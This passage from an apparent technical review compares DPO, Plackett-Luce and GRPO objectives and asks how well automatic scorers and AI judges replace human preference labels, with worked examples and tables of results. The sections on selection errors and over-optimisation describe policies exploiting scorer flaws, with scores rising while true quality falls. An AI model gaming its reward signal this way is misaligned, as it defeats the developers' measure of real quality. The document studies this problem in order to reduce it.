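|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

Plackett-Luce pushes hardest on D, which loses at all three stages.

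Like DPO on a single pair, the six-pair loss and Plackett-Luce ignore the size of the score gaps, so they would train the policy to separate B and C even if the two had scored 0.61 and 0.60. Also, because a fixed scorer always ranks the same samples in the same order, both losses keep falling as the margins grow and never reach a minimum.

One remedy is to leave doubtful comparisons unspecified. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses a likelihood that adds up the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with the comparisons a developer specifies. If B and C count as tied, the likelihood under the sky scores is 0.33 for the ranking A, B, C, D plus 0.16 for A, C, B, D. B and C then get the same push, 0.17, at the start of training.

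*Follow the Winners* (2026) describes another remedy, LiPO's rank-aware loss, which weights each pair by its contribution to a ranking metric. One such metric, discounted cumulative gain, counts the first position in full, the second at 63%, the third at 50% and the fourth at 43%. If the policy already ranks the sky answers correctly and their scores serve as the gains, swapping A and D would change the metric by 1.82 and swapping B and C would change it by 0.10. The loss would therefore give the pair A and D about 17 times the weight of the pair B and C.

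*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead guards against wrong rankings by including the worst possible ranking in the loss. The paper proves that this ranking lists the answers from lowest current score to highest.

### How GRPO uses the scores

GRPO, which dates from 2024, is a simplified form of PPO. It became widely known through its use in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At each step, the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers to a prompt and a scorer rates them. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group average $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

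$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

The sky scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.17, so the advantages are 1.28 for A, 0.43 for B, −0.26 for C and −1.45 for D. Training raises the log-probabilities of A and B and lowers those of C and D in proportion to their advantages. The group average replaces the network that PPO trains to predict future reward.

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, give the full objective, which training maximises. It averages the following quantity over the tokens of each answer, which means dividing by the answer's length, and then over the answers in the group and over prompts:

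$$\min\big(w_{i,t}\,a_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,a_i\big) - \gamma D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the group. Clipping stops a good answer from raising a token's probability further once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and stops a bad answer from lowering it further once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalizes moving away from the reference model, with strength $\gamma$. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that if developers make only one update per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

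Without clipping, the penalty and the division by length, the update is also a sum over pairs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. An answer's distance from the average equals its average distance from all the answers in the group, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i a_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{G^2 s}\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

In GRPO, each pair's weight is proportional to its score gap, so near-ties within a group have little effect. The four images that scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05 get advantages of 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64. GRPO therefore pushes the last three down by similar amounts, whereas Plackett-Luce would initially push the second image up and the fourth down.

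This protection fails when the whole group is nearly tied. Scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives noise in the scores as much weight as large differences.

### Right-or-wrong scores

With scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose a group contains $m$ right and $n$ wrong answers. Its average is $m/G$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/G$. A right answer therefore has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Adding up the gradients gives

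$$\frac{1}{G}\left(m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\bar g_+ - n\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\bar g_-\right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big),$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Their difference is the average of $g_i - g_j$ over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, both prove this identity.

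With eight samples, the weight $\sqrt{mn}/G$ is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when none or all are right.

### What GRPO shares with DPO

DPO's gradient for a pair points in the same direction, raising the better answer's log-probability and lowering the other's. Everything else differs:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Usually stored in advance | Fresh samples from the current policy |
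| Weight of a pair | Falls as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly | Depends on the scores in the group, not on the policy's ranking |
| Clipping | None | Limits change since the policy wrote the group |
| Reference model | Part of every implicit reward | A separate penalty, which developers can leave out |

Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimisation. This is true for a single pair, but the sum over several pairs can point in a different direction when their weights differ. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO cannot be rewritten as DPO, because how GRPO treats a pair depends on the rest of the group. For example, A and B on their own would get advantages of 1 and −1, a difference of 2, but in the group of four the difference is 0.85.

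If developers keep the KL penalty but don't divide by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update follows the original objective, reward minus penalty. That objective has a finite best policy even with a fixed scorer, whereas DPO trained on the same scorer's labels has none.

Truong and colleagues also compared the methods on an agent that uses search and other tools. For DPO, the current policy attempted each task four times, and the best and worst attempts formed a pair. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

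| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| DPO, best against worst of four | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO plus comparisons of single steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |

GRPO on the whole group clearly beat DPO on one pair, even though DPO also had fresh samples. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because the score used to select DPO's pairs also penalised long attempts and tool calls. Comparing matching steps within the two attempts scored higher than GRPO on three of the four tests, so a single pair can supply more information than its overall label.

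### Groups with no contrast

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Such a group has no effect on training. At a success rate of 5%, this happens to 66% of groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but the model had failed all its attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all of them on 7.2%.

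The DAPO method discards groups without contrast and samples new ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this gave the fastest learning but took 3.5 times as many samples. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce the same waste by varying the number of samples per question, since eight may be too few for a hard question and more than an easy one needs.

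### Two answers instead of sixteen

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO with groups of two, although developers have usually assumed that it needs large groups to estimate the average score well. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right answer gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong one gets −1. Otherwise both advantages are zero.

These crude values are correct on average, in that they equal the answer's score minus the model's true success rate $p$. A right answer gets 1 when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. A wrong answer's average advantage is $-p$. Very large groups give the same values divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

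Wu and colleagues trained three models on the MATH dataset and also trained two of them on a second set of problems. The table shows accuracy for the MATH runs, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Group size | Hours | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | untrained | – | 31.8 | 34.3 | 3.6 |
| | 2 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| | 16 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 51.3 | 10.1 |
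| Qwen 7B | untrained | – | 47.2 | 38.4 | 5.0 |
| | 2 | 2.4 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 12.8 |
| | 16 | 9.3 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | untrained | – | 65.1 | 44.1 | 22.4 |
| | 2 | 7.1 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 24.9 |
| | 16 | 38.4 | 76.0 | 58.9 | 27.0 |

Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The loss was fairly consistent, with groups of sixteen having the higher average accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons across five benchmarks and both training sets. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two did better than groups of sixteen in less time once Wu and colleagues replaced pairs without contrast.

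They also argue that small groups are no worse at finding rare correct answers, because eight groups of two contain as many attempts as one group of sixteen. That assumes equal total sampling, but the main experiments used only an eighth as many samples with groups of two as with groups of sixteen. Small groups also put less relative weight on hard problems. By the identity above, with groups of two, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets on average 19% of the weight of one it solves half the time. With groups of sixteen, it gets 32%.

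The result may not carry over to graded scores, which Wu and colleagues did not test. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 however far apart the scores are, so A over B and A over D are again treated the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes two-sample GRPO as a DPO loss, with the policy that wrote the answers as the reference model. The two methods' first updates have the same direction because every DPO margin is zero, but later the weight DPO gives each pair changes with its margin.

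### Combining GRPO with DPO

Yari and Koto add a DPO term to GRPO. From each group, they take every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold, which removes near-ties, and apply the DPO loss with length-adjusted log-probabilities. A group of eight can supply up to 28 pairs. The method adjusts the strength of the DPO term during training so that neither part of the objective dominates.

The pair formula shows that GRPO does use every pair, although they argue that it discards information by reducing these pairwise orderings to one number per answer. The new term adds DPO's extra weight on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. It also addresses a weakness of GRPO's division by length, which spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer over its tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the push per token that a 100-token one gets.

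Yari and Koto trained three models on GSM8K. Compared with GRPO, the combined method changed GSM8K accuracy by only 0.2 points in either direction, but it improved single-attempt accuracy on six other mathematics benchmarks for every model. The gain was 1.9 to 5.6 points on AMC 2023, 0.2 to 0.6 on OlympiadBench, and 1.3 to 2.1 on AIME 2025, which is three to five more correct answers in 240 attempts.

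*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) replaces GRPO's objective instead of adding to it. For each group of fresh samples, it standardises both the scores and the log-ratios the way GRPO standardises scores, then minimises the squared difference between them. This resembles the regression of log-ratios on score differences, but it uses a whole group instead of one pair and has no beta.

At a beta of 1, the best policy for the sky scores has log-ratios of 0.93, −0.07, −0.87 and −2.27. Standardising them gives 1.28, 0.43, −0.26 and −1.45, exactly the advantages of the scores. At a beta of 0.1, the gaps between the log-ratios are ten times as large, but the standardised values are the same. Wang proves that the loss is zero for the best policy at any positive beta. He describes the resulting beta as adapting to each prompt, but since the loss is the same for the best policy at every beta, how far the policy moves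 must depend on the course of training.

Wang reports that GIFT learned faster than GRPO and two of its variants on mathematics. In training with a reward model, GIFT reached a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval than GRPO, with 48.8% against 35.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61.4% against 53.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller GIFT model's answers were almost twice as long as those of its GRPO counterpart. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the smaller GIFT model scored slightly lower than GRPO's (3.0 against 3.2), while the larger one scored higher (15.3 against 7.7). GIFT improved as groups grew to 16 answers, with smaller gains beyond that.

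### Criticisms of the group average

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the group average is a biased measure of a prompt's difficulty. Only groups with both right and wrong answers affect training, and in those groups a hard prompt looks easier than it is. If the model is right 5% of the time, the groups of eight that affect training contain 15% right answers on average. Before division by the standard deviation, a right answer in these groups gets an average advantage of about 0.83, compared with 0.95 if the true success rate were used as the baseline. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues correct for this with weights based on each prompt's estimated difficulty, and report gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

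The bias does less harm than these numbers make it seem. Bay and Yearick show that including an answer's own score in the average shrinks every advantage by the factor $(G-1)/G$ compared with using only the other answers. For groups of eight that factor is 7/8, which reduces 0.95 to 0.83. A higher learning rate can compensate for this shrinkage. Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased over all groups, including those without contrast. Discarding the groups without contrast changes how much weight a prompt gets but not the average direction of its update. Their gains may therefore come from giving hard prompts more weight.

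Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%. In their simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it. But the simulated policy had a separate parameter for each problem, so learning one problem could not help or harm performance on another.

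*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) raises a separate objection, about noise in the updates. Using the group average as the baseline gives the least noisy updates only if changes in the answers' probabilities are unrelated to their scores. As training makes right answers more likely, the best baseline rises above the average. The paper approximates this baseline by adding twice the covariance between scores and log-ratios to the average. In Phi-4-mini, that covariance reached 0.138, which would raise the baseline by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction reduced gradient variance by 25% to 35%.

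## How well automatic scores replace human judgements

Any errors in the scores carry over into the preference pairs, good or bad labels and group advantages built from them. Automatic scoring also still depends on human judgement, which enters every scorer at some earlier stage.

Human judgement enters a reward model through the comparisons in its training data, which people usually made some time ago between other models' answers. The source of these comparisons matters. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several human datasets. All three models got worse when trained on SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Such votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

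When a language model acts as judge, people write the instructions or rubric, and the judge's training usually included human preferences. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. When a program checks answers, people supply the reference answers and tests, and decide which answers count as equivalent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". When a model judges its own answers, or takes a majority vote among them, the only human judgement comes from its earlier training.

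### Agreement with people

Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team and a language model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They also compared gpt-oss-20b with a second judge on a larger set. The numbers in brackets are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
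| Judge and first person | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Judge and second person | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| Two judges, larger set | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but each percentage is based on 50 comparisons and has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. Raw agreement can also be misleading, because although the two judges agreed on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons, their kappa of 0.44 implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. This is probably because the trained models won most of those comparisons.

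A scorer can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, two random people agree 68% of the time, while a scorer that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 80% of the time. A scorer that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other may therefore still make many avoidable errors.

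A scorer's results also vary between benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared many scorers on seven benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. ArmoRM, the reward model used in the experiments with up to 400 samples per prompt, scored 90.4% on the widely used RewardBench but 60.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. On the human preference benchmark, GPT-4o scored 67.7% and the team's own 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.3%.

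### Training on human and automatic labels

An early direct comparison found little difference between human labels and labels from a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a large language model relabel pairs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to train a model much smaller than the labeller.

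Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a third test, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. The AI labels were soft, such as 0.6 against 0.4, while the human labels only recorded which response was preferred. This difference may account for some of the AI labels' success.

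Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. For each synthetic example, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both answers and a larger model picked the better one. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

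Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested, up to $1,000. Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. For helpfulness, results from human data kept improving with more spending, and at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up, and Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% with its best synthetic data.

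These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the answers differed too. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, so fine-tuning on the chosen summaries teaches a model to write like the systems of that time. The win rates also rely on a language model's judgements.

Simply mixing human and synthetic data did not help. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and no mixture beat the better of the two sources alone on average. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from adding AI feedback to human feedback.

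### Sending only some examples to people

A more selective approach has people check only the examples that the scorer probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair, trains a reward model on the labels, and then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label, while weak agreement or disagreement suggests a hard pair or a wrong label.

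The method sends a batch of the doubtful pairs for human labelling. It then trains a new reward model on these labels and the most trustworthy GPT-4o labels, counting each human label four times. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to the fine-tuned starting model's.

| Labels for DPO | Conversations | Summaries |
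|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| All human labels, original | 51.0 | 59.4 |

Targeted labelling beat random labelling with the same number of human labels. However, the "human" labels came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues had flipped 20% to 25% of them to match a reward model trained on the original labels. Another reward model can probably learn these corrected labels more easily than real people's judgements, so the savings may be smaller in practice. The first and last rows give a cleaner comparison because they use the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o's labels did almost as well as the original human ones, although neither set helped much with conversations.

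Liu and colleagues used people to clean existing preference data for reward models. Filtering a sample with several language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their filtering by 0.9 points. In a separate test of the human procedure, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while people who had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2.

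Other methods reduce the need for human labelling. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on uncertainty. In their tests, this cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to extend a few labels to other pairs. In a small human evaluation, IPO with the extended labels beat training on about 100 times as many original labels, but DPO did not.

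In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models rank the answers first, and human annotators start from these rankings. This saves time, but it may bias the annotators towards the reward models' rankings, which would make the human labels a poor check on those models.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is quality plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The scorer then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

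$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With $s = 1$ this is 75%, close to the judge's agreement with people reported above. On average, half of any score then comes from quality and half from noise. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25.

Noise in the scores affects each kind of training data differently. For DPO, the best and worst of four answers differ by 2.9 points on average, and at that gap the label is right 93% of the time. For KTO with a cut at zero, an answer that scores 2.0 is on the wrong side of the cut 8% of the time, and one that scores 0.2 is on the wrong side 44% of the time. For NPO, the model is trained to avoid a good answer that scores low by chance, with no better answer to offset the error.

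Independent noise in the scores makes selection less effective, but taking more samples still improves the average quality. With systematic errors, taking more samples can lower it. Suppose one answer in a hundred gets a score of 10 because of a trick, although the answer's quality is −2. The table shows the averages for the highest-scoring answer.

| Samples | Quality, noise only | Quality, with tricks | Score, with tricks |
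|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 9.5 |

With tricks, quality improves up to about 16 samples and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. Best-against-worst pairs also decline at large $n$, but that decline seemed to come mainly from the rejected answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar calculation in which the scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. As the number of samples grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

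Random mistakes in human labels can become systematic errors, because a reward model trained on them makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which selecting the best of more than 16 answers made the results worse. The labels in that experiment had 25% noise, about the level of disagreement among human annotators.

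### Over-optimisation in DPO

Training can exploit a scorer's errors, just as selection can. This is called over-optimisation, and it also affects DPO on human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak penalty (low beta), most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

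A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted these results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The largest model suffered less than the smallest, and IPO less than DPO. The accuracy of the implicit rewards on preference pairs hardly predicted the quality of the policy, so developers cannot rely on it to decide when to stop.

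*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that most earlier remedies for over-optimization still fail at a beta of 0.01. Its method, IS-DPO, adds importance sampling to DPO. In those tests, IS-DPO avoided the decline associated with over-optimization and stayed closer to the reference model.

Over-optimisation can still occur with fresh samples, and may also occur with a more accurate judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied online DPO for creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes for stories and treated its verdicts as the truth. They then trained smaller judges on these verdicts and used them to label new stories during DPO training. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing, while others gave only a verdict.

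The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the verdict-only judges led to better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Learning from the reference verdicts raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60% to 83%. The Elo rating (a measure based on wins in paired comparisons) of the policy trained with this judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same late step, the policy trained with the original version of the judge had a rating of 542.

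The reference judge was also a verdict-only model, trained the same way as the small verdict-only judges, so it may have shared their errors. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on old answers does not guarantee useful labels once the policy's outputs change.

### Length, style and model family

Language-model judges, especially small ones, are sensitive to the order of the answers. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Raychev and colleagues discarded pairs when the two verdicts cancelled out.

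Length is harder to correct. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on either human or AI labels made answers longer, although the trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length. The 2024 study of over-optimisation also tested DPO with a length penalty, which changed the trade-off between win rate and drift but did not stop the win rate from declining.

Reward models can prefer a worse answer because of its style. RM-Bench tests them on pairs in which style favours the better answer, neither answer, or the worse answer. One leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, chose correctly in 88.9% of pairs when style favoured the better answer, but in 42.1%, which is worse than chance, when it favoured the worse one. Liu and colleagues' newer 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5% on the same two kinds of pair, which suggests that better data can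 remove much of this bias.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. If GPT-4o labels the training data, a policy may learn features that GPT models score highly, and a GPT evaluator may then reward those features. Xu and colleagues used Claude as the evaluator for this reason. They also prompted it to favour concise answers, to counter its bias towards long ones.

### Models that label their own answers

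Self-labelling can work when judging an answer is easier than writing one. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the starting model scored its own answers to requests for help throughout reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

Self-labelling does not reliably correct a model's mistakes. When Xu and colleagues ran their method without human labels, the reward model's accuracy on conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. With targeted labels, it reached 87.7%.

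In majority voting, the model answers a problem many times and its most common final answer becomes the label. DPO then trains on pairs of solutions, one that matches the label and one that does not. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. The table shows how often the vote is right when only two answers are possible.

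| Votes | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More votes help when the model's most common answer is correct, but make an error almost certain when that answer is wrong. DPO then treats the correct solutions as rejected, which can make the next vote even more one-sided. The paper's method updates the policy more cautiously on problems with divided votes, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. It cannot distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident correct one without outside information.

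### Reducing the errors

Combining several scorers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with 75% accuracy, averaging four scorers with independent noise raises accuracy to 85%. If half of the noise variance is common to all four, accuracy reaches only 79%, and adding more such scorers cannot raise it above about 80%. Shared errors are likely in practice, because Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

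Rubrics state explicitly what an answer is judged on. Wang, Zeng and colleagues turned written human feedback into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer is accurate or code is readable, and trained reward models to check answers against them. They kept only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted criteria, mainly by requiring all annotators of an answer to raise a similar point. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three people agreed with the extracted criterion and verdict 88.9% of the time. These verdicts resemble KTO's good and bad labels, but each comes with a reason that a person can check.

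Scoring answers with a program avoids most problems of taste and style if the task has a definite answer. The program's errors come from missing tests and rigid answer formats, which developers can find and fix. But a program that compares final numbers does not check whether the explanation is clear.

For everything else, developers need new human judgements of the trained model's own answers. They can correct an automatic judge's average error by having people label a small random sample of its comparisons. Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% win rate on 10,000 comparisons, and people label 200 of them. If the judge's win rate on those 200 is also 60% but the human win rate is 54%, the corrected estimate is 54%.

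However, the judge may add little precision. If it disagrees with people on 25% of the comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as 200 human labels alone would give. At 10% disagreement, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Giving the judge less weight recovers some benefit at 25% disagreement. *Metric Match* (2026) tries to get more from each human label by using several judges' scores to choose which texts people should label.

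The scorer that labelled the training data cannot show whether training improved quality. In the example with tricks, its average score rises from 3.6 to 9.5 while quality falls from 0.8 to −1.7. DMAPO's two evaluations of its Mistral model showed a similar gap.

Measuring quality with a different automatic judge from the one used for training or selection is better than reusing the same judge, but the two may share errors. *APLOT* (2025) selects answers with one reward model and measures their quality with another, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a version of which did worse than chance on the hardest RM-Bench pairs. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also tests DPO with a reward model that was not used in training, and states that this is not human validation. The strongest evidence that AI labels can replace human ones is therefore still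 the 2023 comparison, in which people judged the trained models' answers. That comparison covered only summaries and dialogue and did not use DPO.
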